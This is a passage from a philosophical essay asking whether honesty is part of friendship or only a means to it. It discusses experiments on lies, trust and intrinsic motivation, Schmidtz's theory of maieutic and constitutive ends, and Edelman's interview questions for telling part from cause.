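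The defect claim can still be true in this case if Ana's lie deprived the friendship of something, even though the loss was worth accepting. One way to check is to remove the reason for the lie. Suppose Ben could hear the truth about his novel without pain and would enjoy arguing about it. If Ana would then much rather tell him, honesty mattered to the friendship all along. A surprise party is different. When Ana tells Ben they are going to the dentist and takes him to a room full of his friends, she does not wish she could have told him the truth, and he does not feel later that anything was missing.

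Ben would laugh about the party, but he might be furious to learn that Ana had praised his plan to leave his job only to keep him happy. Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts* describes research by Emma Levine, Matthew Lupoli and Adam Eric Greenberg that supports this distinction. They found that well-meant lies can cause strong resentment, and that people welcome them mainly when the benefit is unequivocal, as when a lie brings them money. It isn't clear that Ben is better off believing in a bad plan, so Ana would be deciding that for him.

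According to *Value and Friendship* (2006), friendship consists in appropriate attitudes to the goods and evils in a friend's life. On that view, the component of friendship might be caring about what happens to Ben, including whether he understands his own situation, rather than honesty itself. Telling him the truth would be the usual way to act on that care. At his deathbed, Ana could care about his understanding but care more about his fear. This explains the kind lie well, but it explains less well why Ben would object to lies that make no difference to his life, such as an invented story about Ana's schooldays. The argument about knowing and liking each other explains that objection better.

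In *Friendship and Moral Danger*, Cocking and Kennett (2000) describe friends who lie in a different way. In a case they discuss, Carl shows his friend Dave the body of a man called Mustapha. Dave wants to call the police, but Carl begs him not to, saying he could not cope with jail. Dave helps him hide the body in someone else's coffin, and later they both tell Mustapha's widow and son that they know nothing. Cocking and Kennett argue that a relationship that leads people astray like this can properly be called a friendship, and that such relationships are valuable in their own right.

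If they are correct, a friend need not be an honest person. But Dave lies for Carl, not to him. Carl showed him the body, and Dave told him frankly that they should call the police. The two are very honest with each other, so the case does not count against the claim that honesty with each other is part of friendship. It does show that "honesty" here must mean something narrower than the virtue of honesty.

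A harder case for the defect claim is a pair of amateur poets who have agreed always to praise each other's work. Both know that the praise means little, and both enjoy it. It would be odd to call their friendship defective for this. So frankness about poems may be like golf on a holiday, which is part of some good holidays but not others. Yet each poet relies on the other to have made the agreement sincerely. The defect claim is most plausible for lies that a friend has not accepted and would mind if he knew.

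### Experiments on lies and trust

Psychologists have mostly tested claims related to the strengthening claim, rather than the claim itself. In *Prosocial lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) asked whether lying always reduces trust. In one of their experiments, 121 people online each received a message about a coin toss from a partner, the Sender, who knew that the coin had landed on heads. If the participant guessed correctly, the Sender earned $2 and the participant nothing. If the participant guessed wrongly, the Sender earned $1.75 and the participant $1. A Sender who lied therefore gave up 25 cents to help the participant. After learning all this, participants could keep a dollar or pass it to the Sender, in which case it would triple. The Sender could then return half or keep everything. Of the participants whose Sender had lied, 56 per cent passed the dollar, compared with 32 per cent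 of those whose Sender had told the truth.

The truthful Sender in this experiment was also the selfish one. Levine and Schweitzer separated the two in an experiment with 312 people, who learned how a Sender had treated somebody else:

| What the Sender did | Participants who trusted the Sender with money |
|---|---|
| Told a lie that helped the other person | 48% |
| Told a truth that helped the other person | 47% |
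| Told a truth that served the Sender | 26% |
| Told a lie that served the Sender | 24% |

Whether the Sender had lied made almost no difference to trust, but helping nearly doubled it. The game, however, measures only whether people expect kindness. In a further experiment with 457 people, the Sender had a record of four helpful lies or four unhelpful truths. Some participants played the money game, and again more of them trusted the liar (57 per cent against 40). Others could either rely on the Sender's statement about a jar of coins or pay to check it. Of these, 37 per cent relied on the liar and 57 per cent on the truth-teller. Levine has since said more generally that even a lie that makes people trust the liar's kindness leaves them less ready to believe what the liar says.

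These participants were strangers playing for a dollar or two. Levine and Taya Cohen studied honesty in ordinary life in *You can handle the truth* (2018). They randomly assigned people to be honest, to be kind, or to be conscious of how they communicated. Chicago Booth reports that the honest group had to be honest with everyone in their lives for three days, while other people only imagined doing so. In two further experiments, which UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think* summarizes, participants answered difficult personal questions honestly with someone close to them, or gave that person negative feedback. Throughout, people expected honesty to be less pleasant and less good for their relationships than it was. These results show that people were too pessimistic about honesty, but they do not show that honesty does a friendship more good than tact.

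Later work goes beyond money games, though it does not repeat Levine and Schweitzer's experiments. In one study in *Deception is associated with reduced social connection*, pairs of strangers chatted by text for 25 minutes. Participants randomly assigned to lie felt less close to their partners than those who told the truth. They also rated their partners as less honest, apparently because their own lies had made them suspicious.

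Le, Chee and colleagues (2025), in *Expressed and Perceived Honesty Benefits Relationships Even When Couples Are Not Accurate*, studied 214 romantic couples, together for 15 years on average. Each person privately wrote down something they wanted their partner to change, then raised it with the partner in a six-minute conversation on video. On seven-point scales, for each extra point of honesty speakers reported, their own satisfaction with the relationship was about 0.9 points higher and their partners' about 0.3 points higher. For each extra point of honesty listeners perceived, their own satisfaction was about 0.8 points higher and the speakers' about 0.2 points higher. It made no further difference whether the two agreed about how honest the speaker had been.

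Le and colleagues did not assign anyone to be honest or dishonest, so happy couples may find honesty easier, although most of the results held when the researchers accounted for earlier satisfaction. Speakers also rated their own honesty at 6.6 out of 7 on average, so the study had little reported dishonesty to examine. Observers rated honesty by comparing each speaker's private note with what the speaker then said. These ratings did not reliably predict either partner's reported satisfaction just after the talk, but they did predict the listener's satisfaction three months later.

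### What the effects can show

Results like these can give Ana a reason to be honest or take one away. If research showed that honesty never won back anybody's trust, her only reason to be honest would come from her idea of friendship, as it did when Ben was emigrating.

Some of the outcomes that researchers measure, such as closeness, are plausibly parts of friendship. Even if honesty makes friends closer, that does not show that honesty is also a part, because a good dinner makes people feel closer without being part of friendship. Nor would a harmful effect show that honesty is not a part. Frank criticism might strain the affection between two friends even though the criticism and the affection are both parts of their friendship. Good friendships would then be harder to keep up.

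Satisfaction is an especially poor test of the defect claim, which is about the difference between a friendship in which Ana lies to Ben and one in which she tells him the truth. In the couples study, listeners who thought their partners had been honest were more satisfied, whether or not the partners agreed. Ben could therefore report the same satisfaction in both friendships if he never discovered the lies.

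A more relevant experiment would ask people to compare two friendships that were equally warm, trusting and long-lasting, one of which contained serious lies that nobody ever discovered. If most people thought the two equally good, that would count heavily against the defect claim as an account of what people ordinarily mean by a good friendship. If they preferred the honest one, we would still need to know why. Jensen, Levine and colleagues, in *Lying is ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, found that people approve of some lies and yet prefer unconditional honesty, and they trace the preference to a desire to avoid harmful lies. Someone who prefers honest friends for that reason values honesty as protection against harm. To find out whether she also values it as part of friendship, an experimenter would have to convince her that the undiscovered lies would never do any harm, which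 people may find hard to believe.

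## Schmidtz: four kinds of end

Even if honesty is part of friendship, someone could want a friendship only for the contracts it brings in. To know whether she values honesty for itself, we also have to know how she values the friendship. Schmidtz's essay *Choosing Ends* (1994, revised 2008) provides terms for this, although he wrote it to answer a different question.

Schmidtz's epigraph is Bertrand Russell's claim that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". On that instrumentalist view, every chain of reasons stops at an end that nobody can justify. Schmidtz wants to show that a person can have a good reason for choosing even that final end. He uses only the means-end reasoning that instrumentalists already accept.

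### One run, three kinds of end

Schmidtz gives the example of a woman who goes for a two-mile run. The run is a final end if she just wants to be out running, an instrumental end if she runs for her health, and a constitutive end if she wants aerobic exercise. He credits the distinction between instrumental and constitutive ends to Ackrill and says he also borrows from the philosopher Scott MacDonald.

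She might take the same route at the same speed in all three cases, but her reasons for running differ and call for different criticisms. According to Schmidtz, we criticize an instrumental end by asking whether pursuing it helps to secure the further end, and a constitutive end by asking whether pursuing it constitutes pursuing the further end.

Suppose a man wants aerobic exercise and plans to get it by playing golf from an electric buggy. We don't need a long-term study of golfers to see that his plan fails, because riding in a buggy isn't aerobic exercise. Facts about his body can still matter. Whether a brisk walk would count depends on how hard his heart and lungs work during it, not on how healthy he is months later.

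The question works for specifications, such as the suit in Schmidtz's clothing example, but needs adjusting for components, such as the tie. A suit can fail as a way of being well dressed, for example at a beach barbecue. But a tie would always fail the same test, because a tie alone is not a suit. For a component, we have to ask instead whether it belongs in the whole.

In a footnote, Schmidtz rejects Irwin's view that people who deliberate about the constituents of an end are deliberating about the end itself. A man can wonder whether to wear a maroon tie without wondering whether to wear a suit, and a runner can wonder whether to run two miles without wondering whether to exercise.

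Schmidtz is right about ties, but the man in that example knows what a suit is before he chooses a tie. Nora changed her idea of a good holiday while choosing one, so deliberating about constituents did affect her end. Still, she never asked whether to want a good holiday at all, and finding a cottage could not have settled that. Schmidtz needs something else to explain how a person could have a reason to take up a new final end.

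### Kate's career

As a teenager, Kate did not know what she wanted to do with her life, but she wanted goals to pursue, and in particular she wanted to settle on a career. She later concluded that becoming a surgeon would give her the career she wanted, and she went to medical school. She might have wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, but Schmidtz is interested in the case where she comes to pursue surgery as an end in itself.

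Schmidtz calls Kate's teenage goal a *maieutic end*, meaning an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The word comes from the Greek for midwifery and has been used to describe Socrates' teaching, which helped students give birth to knowledge they already had. Kate similarly acquires a final end in the course of achieving her maieutic one. Other examples are choosing a subject to study at university and finding someone to marry.

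The goals of settling on a career and getting exercise are both too vague to act on until a person chooses something definite. But choosing surgery already achieves the goal of settling on a career, whereas choosing to run is only a first step towards getting exercise. If the runner twists her ankle at the first corner, she gets neither her two miles nor her exercise. If Kate fails her second-year exams, she does not become a surgeon, but she had still settled on a career goal, as she wanted to do as a teenager.

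In Schmidtz's terms, the runner *pursues* one goal as a way of pursuing another, while Kate *chooses* one goal as a way of achieving another. The labels also apply to different goals in the chain. The run is a constitutive end because it serves a further end, whereas settling on a career is a maieutic end because Kate chooses surgery for its sake.

### Does Kate still operate in order to have a career?

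An obvious objection is that if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, surgery is only her means to having one and can't be a final end. Schmidtz replies that this confuses choosing an end with pursuing it. Choosing surgery served a goal Kate had then, but it doesn't follow that she serves the same goal when she operates on somebody now.

MacDonald suggested a more careful version of the objection. To choose something specifically as a final end, a person has to regard it as good in itself. That is also her reason for pursuing it, so her reasons for choosing it and for pursuing it must be the same. Schmidtz answers with his own case. He writes partly because he loves writing, but that devotion may also have made it possible for him to get a job at a research university. He may even have known, when he began to develop the taste, that good things happen to people who love to write.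 If his reason for nurturing that love had to remain his reason for writing, he would have no chance of wanting to write after he retired, and he asks whether that is plausible.

He also describes a student who is torn between several subjects. If she expects that studying philosophy will lead her to see it as good in itself, she can choose it partly for that reason, even though she does not see it that way yet. So she can take account of both what she values now and what she expects to value later.

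These examples show that a person's reasons for choosing something can differ from her later reasons for pursuing it. Schmidtz says psychology must determine how often this happens. He accepts that some surgeons operate for the money, which makes surgery an instrumental end for them, and that others do it to keep busy, which makes it a constitutive one. His argument requires only that someone like Kate could do it for its own sake. Because the two sets of reasons can differ, Kate's reason for taking up surgery isn't enough to show how she values it now. A surgeon who would operate without pay might truthfully say she took it up because she needed a career.

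Schmidtz argues that a person can value something without pursuing it, in reply to a critic who might object that Kate still wants to have a career and that this desire keeps her working as a surgeon. His car is valuable to him the whole time he owns it, but he only has to chase it if he parks on a hill and the brake fails. Likewise, Kate values having a career but doesn't need to pursue one, because she already has it.

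This reply works less well for people who must keep working to keep what they have. A surgeon on yearly contracts may accept extra shifts so that she will still have a career next year. She is pursuing a career though she already has one. To find out whether Kate is in the same position, we could imagine the hospital offering her a permanent management job with the same pay and standing. If she would take it and never think about surgery again, operating was just her way of having a career. If she would miss operating, she also values it apart from the career it gives her.

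### When the further end disappears

If Kate operates only for prestige and stops caring about prestige, she no longer has a reason to be a surgeon. The same applies when someone pursues a constitutive end only for the sake of a further end. For example, a surgeon who operates only to keep busy has no reason to continue once she would rather be idle.

A maieutic end disappears in a different way. Once Kate has settled on surgery, she no longer has the goal of settling on a career. Schmidtz says this goal returns only if she rejects surgery and longs for something new. Losing the teenage goal doesn't make surgery pointless, because she lost it by achieving it and now has goals as a surgeon.

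Schmidtz compares this with someone who would be healthier if she ate broccoli for its taste than if she ate it for her health. She has a reason to acquire a final end, much as Bob in Pruss's example has a reason to want to win at tennis. But her reason depends on her continuing to want to be healthy, whereas Kate's reason for choosing surgery doesn't depend on her continuing to want to settle on a career.

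However, particular maieutic ends also serve a broader one, which Schmidtz calls finding things to live for. Kate can't finish with this end as easily, because a person can always have more or less to live for. Even with a career and a husband, she might go on looking for more. Perhaps, then, she pursues her career and loves her husband as means to having something to live for, and neither is really a final end.

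To answer this, Schmidtz supposes that Kate's husband dies in a car accident. If her devotion to him had only been a means of having someone to live for, it should end as soon as he can no longer serve that purpose, and she should be back where she started, looking for somebody to marry. But she can't simply go back, because the empty place he has left in her life can no longer be filled by just anybody, as it could before she met him.

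What Kate grieves for is better evidence of this than the difficulty of replacing her husband. If she is sorry that he will never see the garden he planted, she minds the loss for his sake as well as her own. The difficulty of replacing him isn't proof by itself, because a man who has typed on the same keyboard for thirty years may find it very hard to switch, even though he only ever valued it for typing.

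### A chain with no loose end

So far, a sceptic could still say that Kate simply finds herself wanting something to live for, and that reason can't criticize this want. Schmidtz has a bolder model in which the chain of means and ends forms a circle. Settling on a career is a constitutive means to finding something to live for, since it is one way of doing so. Having something to live for strengthens Kate's will to live, which helps her survive. She first wanted to survive merely by instinct, but survival then becomes a means to her final ends, since she has to be alive to operate on patients. Every choice in the circle has a reason, although she had to begin with a desire she never chose.

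Each step in the circle rests on a claim about human psychology that could be false, so the circle is not trivial. But Schmidtz says he aims to show how final ends can be rational as choices, not as ends in themselves. A burglar absorbed in planning his next job also has something to live for, and this model gives no reason to think he chose badly.

Schmidtz does give some standards for comparing ends. Kate's friends find her jazz guitar playing intolerable, so playing will never give her the sense of competence she gets from medicine. Being satisfied with a choice is not enough. A chess grand master may find chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to care about anything else. He might be as satisfied as he is capable of being and still have less to live for than he could have had. Nora's choice between nursing and law raised a similar difficulty, since being glad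 later was weak evidence that she had chosen correctly.

### Parts of wholes that people want for something else

The runner who wanted exercise must have had some reason for wanting it. Suppose the reason was only her health. Her run is still a constitutive means to exercise, but exercise only helps to cause health. A pill that did as much for her health could replace the exercise, and the run along with it. So her run is a constitutive means that she values only instrumentally.

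When someone wants a thing only as part of a larger whole, how she values it depends on how she values the whole. If she wants the whole only for some result, she wants the part only for that result too. If she wants the whole for itself, the part is not merely instrumental, though she may not care about it in isolation. This rule applies only to what she wants *as* a part, so if she also runs for the sake of running, the pill would not remove that reason.

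MacDonald treats "for the sake of" as transitive in his 1991 paper on Aquinas, *Ultimate Ends in Practical Reasoning*, according to a reader's notes (2010). If the woman runs for the sake of exercise and exercises for the sake of her health, then she runs for the sake of her health. But being a part does not carry over in this way. Although the run is exercise, and exercise leads to health, the run isn't part of her health.

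The same is true of a longer chain. Leo has a job interview at a bank and plans to wear a suit and tie.

| What Leo does | How it serves the next step |
|---|---|
| Puts on a tie | It is part of putting on his suit |
| Puts on the suit | It is his way of being well dressed |
| Is well dressed | It helps to cause a good impression |
| Makes a good impression | It helps to cause a job offer |

If the bank decides on Wednesday to interview Leo by telephone, he has no reason to put on the tie. His uncle, who likes to be well dressed even when he has breakfast alone, would still have a reason to put on his. The tie is as much a part of the suit for Leo as for his uncle, but his uncle wants to be well dressed for its own sake, whereas Leo wants it only for the job.

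Now suppose the interview is by video, and the camera shows Leo only from the chest up. The trousers are part of his suit, but they can't help him make a good impression, so he could wear pyjama bottoms and lose nothing he cares about. His uncle would lose something by doing the same, because he would no longer be properly dressed. So someone who wants a whole only for a result has reason to include a part only if it helps with that result.

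In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz gives a similar chain. He might want a better wardrobe because he cares about his appearance, care about his appearance because he wants a promotion, and want a promotion because he cares about his career. He describes each narrower goal as "part of what one does in pursuit of a broader goal". This description covers causes as well as parts, since buying a ticket is part of what a traveller does in pursuit of reaching Edinburgh. Better clothes are plausibly part of a better appearance, and a promotion may be part of a career, but a better appearance only helps to cause the promotion. So even if he wants the career for itself, his new jacket is not part of it, and he would not need the jacket to get promoted if his manager ignored appearance.

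An activity can produce an end without being merely instrumental. Schmidtz mentions people who build model ships. Their work produces a ship they find beautiful, but they also want the work to be delicate and intricate, and there would be no point in building a ship that took only a moment to assemble. Buying a finished ship would be quicker, but they want to build the ship as well as have it.

Ana's case can also form a chain, from telling Ben what she thinks of his plan, to being honest with him, to being his friend. If she wants the friendship for itself, nothing in this chain is a means to a later result.

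The friendship may in turn be part of living well, not merely a means to it. On MacDonald's account, as the notes describe it, a mother can love her children both for their own sake and as part of living well. *Rationality within Reason* adds that spouses and children fully enrich our lives only when we see their value as going far beyond that enrichment. Cherishing them then becomes part of a good life, not just a cause of it. But Ana doesn't need to have any such final goal in mind. In *Toward Moral Science*, Schmidtz (2024) writes that he has never met anyone whose whole life was observably aimed at an ultimate target.

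If Ana wanted the friendship only for the contracts that Ben hands out, then by the same rule she would want to be honest with him only for the contracts. But Ana's reason for being friends with Ben affects what kind of friendship they have, because if she cared only about the contracts, she would drop him when he resigned. Leo's suit, by contrast, is the same whether he wears it for a salary or for the pleasure of being well dressed. If we learn that he is wearing a tie as part of his suit, we still have to ask why he wants the suit. If Ana truthfully says that she is honest with Ben as part of being his friend, and she is his friend for his own sake, she has already told us that she does not want the friendship merely for a result.

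## Experiments on means that come to feel like ends, 2014–2026

To say truthfully why she is honest with Ben, Ana has to know why, and she may judge by how being honest feels. If it seems to need no further purpose, she may conclude that it is part of their friendship rather than a way to get something from it. But psychologists have found that this feeling depends on how closely a person associates an activity with its goal. People can associate an activity with its effects as well as with a whole it belongs to, so the feeling could arise in either case.

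### Fusion

Psychologists call a person *intrinsically motivated* when she sees an activity as its own end. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (2018), Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues propose that this happens to the degree that the activity and its goal have fused in her mind. In their review *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley give the example of a stroll in the park. Someone out for a stroll would find it strange to be asked "What are you doing this for?" If she crosses the same park on her way to work, she watches her pace so that she arrives on time and not too sweaty, and the walk feels like a means.

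Means and ends can fuse to different degrees. For example, an employee who takes a report home because she finds it absorbing still thinks of her salary as separate from the report.

Kruglanski and colleagues name four things that strengthen the association between an activity and its goal. The first is repetition, as when someone often feels that she expresses herself in a certain task. The second is a unique link, where few other activities achieve the goal and the activity serves few other goals. The third is similarity between the activity and the goal, as a training course resembles self-improvement more than it resembles relaxation. The fourth is timing, with a stronger association when the goal arrives during the activity or soon after it.

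Repetition is how Mill's miser came to love money. A plain cause can meet all four conditions well enough to fuse with its effect, even though the three besides repetition closely resemble the marks that usually distinguish a part from a cause. For example, a drug may be the only one that relieves a patient's pain, and it may work within minutes, several times a day. The drug only causes the patient to feel well, but Fishbach and Woolley describe opioid addiction as a state in which the person can no longer separate the medicine from feeling well.

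An activity can also be part of an end without feeling like part of it. A second violinist with forty bars of dull accompaniment may long for the concert to end, though her notes are as much a part of the performance as the tune. Likewise, Ana may dread telling Ben that his plan is bad.

The theory makes the content of the activity irrelevant, since any activity could in principle fuse with any goal. According to Fishbach and Woolley, a gambler who is after money may experience pulling a lever as an end in itself. A traveller who gets a vaccination because she is curious about a foreign country does not experience the injection that way, although curiosity is supposedly a typical intrinsic motive. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski (2019), in *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*, question a long tradition in the social sciences that treats the relation between means and ends as "essentially arbitrary".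 The association between an activity and a goal may well be arbitrary, but whether the activity is part of that goal depends on what the activity is.

### Paying people sooner

In *It's about time* (2018), Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach tested whether getting a benefit sooner makes an activity feel more like its own end. In one study, they asked some people to think about what they got from a late-night news show while watching, such as learning something new, and others to think about what they would get later, such as something to talk about. Those who considered the immediate benefits were more intrinsically motivated to watch.

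In another study, people read a book excerpt for pay and expected a bonus either immediately or in a month. Those expecting it immediately found the excerpt more enjoyable and interesting, and were more willing to keep reading in their free time. Further studies found that an earlier reward improved the experience of the activity without making its outcome seem more important, and that the timing had an effect independent of the reward's size.

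Learning something is plausibly part of watching the news, whereas a conversation the next day is a result of it. The people who thought about what they were learning may therefore have been attending to part of the activity rather than a result. But the bonus for reading was a result of reading whether it came immediately or a month later. Intrinsic motivation rose in both studies, so researchers cannot tell from a high rating whether the benefit a person has in mind is part of the activity or only a result of it.

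Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, repeated the reading experiment with 87 students at a Chinese university, using a translation of the *Meditations*. One group expected an extra 5 yuan as soon as the session ended, another expected it three days later, and the rest expected nothing extra. Before anyone received the extra money, the students rated their interest and enjoyment on seven-point scales. Ratings averaged 5.2 among those expecting the money at once, 4.4 among those expecting it later and 3.8 among those expecting nothing extra. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

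Liu and colleagues worried that students had mistaken their pleasure about the money for pleasure in the book. So they ran the experiment again with 58 students, who came back after three days to read another extract. By then the early group had received their 5 yuan and had no more money coming, while the others were about to be paid. If the prospect of money was inflating the ratings, the students who were still waiting should have given higher ones, but their ratings were lower, averaging 4.4 against the early group's 5.2.

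This is some evidence that the early group did enjoy the reading more. But the difference only just reached statistical significance, and Liu and colleagues accept that the result does not fully rule out the mistake. A student might also have remembered the first session fondly because she left it with money. In any case, the 5 yuan is not part of reading the *Meditations*. A student could sincerely tell an interviewer that she enjoyed the book for itself, and still have enjoyed it less if the money had come later.

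### Crackers that make you strong

Telling people that something is useful could make it less appealing to them if a second goal weakens the link between an activity and its original goal. Maimaran and Fishbach (2014), in *If It's Useful and You Know It, Do You Eat?*, tested this at a day-care centre in Evanston, Illinois. An experimenter read each child a picture story about a girl called Tara who has a snack. In some versions the snack made Tara strong, or she knew it would help her learn to read or count. The experimenter then offered the child the same food and recorded how much the child ate.

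| What the food was good for | Ages | Children in the analysis | Useful food | No message about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being strong | 4½–5½ | 57 | 3.1 crackers | 9.1 crackers |
| Being strong | 3–4 | 44 | 4.7 crackers | 10.0 crackers |
| Knowing how to read | 4–5 | 57 | 3.6 carrots | 7.1 carrots |
| Counting to 100 | 3½–4½ | 41 | 7.6 g of carrots | 17.1 g of carrots |
| Counting to 100 | 3½–4½ | 47 | 5.3 crackers | 10.8 crackers |

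In the reading study, the carrots were wooden, and the children took as many as they said they wanted to eat. Two of the studies also had a version that described the food as "yummy". Children who heard that version took an average of 7.2 crackers or 6.5 carrots, not reliably different from the number taken by children who heard no message. So the mention of usefulness, rather than simply being given a reason to eat, put children off the food.

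Maimaran and Fishbach think the children inferred that a food that is good for one thing must be less good for another, such as tasting nice. They included reading and counting because children may already have learned that healthy food tastes worse, but are unlikely to have learned this about food that helps with counting. In the study of three- and four-year-olds, the children also held their hands apart to show how yummy the crackers were. Those who had heard about strength opened them to 76 per cent of their full span on average, compared with 98 per cent for the rest. Two other measures of liking showed no clear difference. One used smiley faces, and in the other the child placed a model cracker between an ice cream and an onion.

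About two weeks after the first study, the experimenters offered the crackers again to 35 of the children, this time without a story. Those who had heard that crackers make you strong ate an average of 7.3 crackers, and those who had heard that they were yummy ate 7.9. Remembering the message made no difference. Maimaran and Fishbach conclude that the effect depends on thinking about the food's usefulness at the time, rather than on knowing about it.

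The samples were small, and all the children came from one day-care centre. With only 35 children in the follow-up, a small lasting effect could easily have gone unnoticed. But the immediate effect was large and appeared in all five studies. A cracker's taste is part of the experience of eating it, while strength would be a later result. The story changed only what the children had in mind, not the taste or any effect on strength.

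Fishbach and Woolley report similar effects in adults. People spent longer on a treadmill when they focused on the experience of working out than when they focused on what it would achieve. Students in a cafeteria took almost 30 per cent fewer turnips when these were labelled as a healthy choice than when they were labelled as having a honey and balsamic glaze. In another experiment, counting their steps made people enjoy a walk less.

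But an extra reason for doing something does not always weaken the original one. Firefighters who both enjoyed their work and wanted to help others signed up for more overtime than those with only one motive. Fishbach and Woolley say that researchers do not yet understand well when an extra reason supports an activity and when it undermines it. So Ana's wish to regain Ben's trust might make honesty feel more like a tactic, or it might simply give her another reason to be honest.

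### Enjoyment and importance

*Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (Woolley et al., 2025) examines whether people stick to a goal because they enjoy pursuing it or because they value the outcome. The researchers surveyed 2,000 American adults who had made New Year's resolutions and contacted them again about every four months. Only 577 completed all four surveys.

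At New Year, people rated their resolutions higher for usefulness and importance (6.3 out of 7) than for enjoyment and engagement (5.4). But enjoyment modestly predicted how well they later said they had kept the resolution, with coefficients of 0.22, 0.10 and 0.08 over the three intervals. Usefulness and importance did not reliably predict this over the first interval. Woolley et al. found a similar pattern among adults in China, and again when they counted the steps that Americans walked over two weeks.

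They also ran an experiment to see whether raising intrinsic motivation would make people use a health app more over 24 hours. It did, but the effect was smaller than they had expected, and they recruited more participants to check it.

These results support the idea that people persist with what they enjoy, as the theory of fusion predicts. They are only indirect evidence for fusion itself, since the resolution survey did not measure whether people thought of the activity and its goal as one thing.

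The survey's questions also show why intrinsic motivation, as psychologists measure it, differs from valuing something as part of an end. The survey measured intrinsic motivation by asking whether the resolution was enjoyable, engaging and a positive experience, and extrinsic motivation by asking whether it was useful, life-changing and "important for you to do". Suppose Ana had resolved to be honest with Ben. She would probably call this important and not at all enjoyable, so she would score as mainly extrinsically motivated. Yet she may think honesty is important because it is part of friendship, not because of anything it will bring her. Hardly any of the resolutions raised this problem, since only 4.5 per cent were about relationships, while about 40 per cent were about physical health.

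### Asking people why

Fishbach and Woolley say that someone asked why she takes a stroll could answer only that she does it in order to take a stroll, "which is hardly a satisfying explanation". Given time, she will probably come up with a better reason, such as the fresh air or her doctor's advice. That reason may be true, but she may not have had it in mind when she set out, and thinking of it now may make the stroll seem to her a little more like a treatment.

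The cracker and treadmill experiments support the last step of this story, that attending to a useful effect can make an activity less appealing. They do not show how often people think of such an effect when simply asked "Why?", because the researchers pointed out the benefit to them.

There is better evidence that the reasons people offer depend on who is listening. In one study that Fishbach and Woolley describe, MBA students acting as job candidates chose between a pitch that stressed having a good experience at work and one that stressed advancing a career. They had a chance to win $100 if they picked the pitch that most of another group, playing recruiters, would prefer. Most picked the career pitch, but most recruiters preferred the experience pitch. When the researchers asked candidates to first imagine whom they would want to hire, the candidates chose the experience pitch about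 as often as recruiters did. A person who expects an interviewer to respect practical reasons may likewise give practical ones.

People's answers also depend on when they are asked. Woolley and Fishbach offered people a choice between listening to "Hey Jude" and listening to a loud alarm clock for about 10 per cent more money. Most chose the alarm, and they were more likely to regret their choice than those who chose the song. They were thinking about the pay when they chose, but cared more about the noise while listening. Similarly, someone who explains on Friday why she is going to visit a friend on Sunday may mention what the visit will achieve, but not think about that during the visit.

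So a person who answers "Why?" by naming a useful effect may also value the activity for other reasons. An interviewer could reduce the risk of missing those reasons by asking what the activity is like before asking what it is good for. The interviewer could also ask again another day without mentioning benefits, since the children's appetite for crackers came back once nobody was talking about strength.

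An activity is not necessarily part of a larger end just because a person can name no further purpose for it. A gambler who knows he will lose money may keep pulling the lever only because he finds it exciting, but pulling a lever is not part of being rich.

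## Edelman's interview questions for telling part from cause, 2021

A single "Why?" may not reveal whether a person values an activity as part of an end or only for its effects, but several questions together might. Edelman, a philosopher and entrepreneur, proposed a set of them in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, a draft from August 2021. He wanted an alternative to revealed preference, the economic practice of treating people's choices as evidence of what benefits them. A woman who buys a car because her town has no buses reveals a preference for cars, although a bus might have suited her better. Edelman wanted to give more weight to choices that express a person's values, so he needed a way to distinguish them from choices people make only because they have to.

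### Attentional policies

In Edelman's example, he says something witty to his colleagues, choosing that remark over saying nothing and over his second-best joke. But he had made a bigger choice earlier, to look out for witty things to say. Otherwise he would have had no jokes to choose from. He calls a habit like this an *attentional policy*, which people follow regularly, or in a certain setting, without weighing the costs and benefits each time.

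These policies compete, since someone looking for a witty remark may miss the chance to make a kind one. They also have to be more specific than a word like "honesty". One honest person notices what she feels about each subject and lets it show, while another watches for false impressions her listener may be getting and corrects them.

An interviewer can check whether someone really has a policy by asking when she recently followed it and what options she noticed because of it. The person being interviewed should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for instance, doesn't try to be vulnerable when giving directions to a stranger.

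### Constitutive judgement

Edelman compares three people who adopt attentional policies for different reasons. A driver watches the road because he doesn't want to crash. An employee is careful with his speech at work because his boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely. A third person has decided to be more honest with friends after recently telling one of them about a struggle. Since that conversation, the friendship has felt stronger and more intimate, he has found it easier to think of what to say, and the friend has been unexpectedly helpful.

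All three people notice benefits and find them persuasive. The driver and the employee make what Edelman calls an *instrumental judgement*, which rests on expected benefits and drawbacks. The honest friend makes a *constitutive judgement*. He takes the benefits as evidence that honesty is part of any good relationship he might build, or of the person he wants to be. Edelman calls this "a part-whole claim, or a claim to synergy".

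To judge whether honesty is part of friendship, a person might ask whether friendship is impossible without honesty (the necessity claim) or in some way lesser without it (the defect claim). Edelman adds the question of whether some kind of wholeness appears only when a friendship is honest.

The word "synergy" makes the idea looser than a claim about parts. Sleep and exercise go together because each makes the other easier, but sleep isn't part of exercise. Someone could likewise decide that honesty and friendship go together and still think that honesty only helps friendship.

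The honest friend's evidence has the same weakness. His friend helped him with a problem because he had opened up, which equally supports the instrumental claim that honesty strengthens friendships. The new intimacy is better evidence, if part of being intimate is letting the other person know you. Edelman accepts that constitutive judgements can be mistaken. He thinks a person should reconsider one if she comes to believe that she got the overall pattern wrong. He considers instrumental judgements more delicate, because they need a more or less complete account of costs and benefits.

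He also suggests that people make constitutive judgements to save effort. Someone who decides once that honesty belongs in friendship doesn't have to work out the effects of being honest in every conversation. That is true, but a driver saves the same effort by always fastening his seat belt, so saving effort doesn't distinguish constitutive judgements from instrumental ones.

### Diffuse benefits

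Edelman had earlier doubted that anyone could tell part from cause. In Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Two Things Oft Called Values*, an early draft for an online textbook, he imagines that he has not been honest with a friend and feels terrible about it. On Monday he tells the friend the truth to clear the air. He notices so many good effects that by Tuesday he has decided to be honest in all his relationships, and he finds it hard to imagine a good life without honesty.

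Edelman describes the honesty on Monday as having a focused purpose, and the honesty on Tuesday as being for *diffuse benefits* that were no longer being tracked. He rejects the more obvious description, that honesty was an instrumental value on Monday and an intrinsic one on Tuesday, because he doubts that the two "can be systematically separated".

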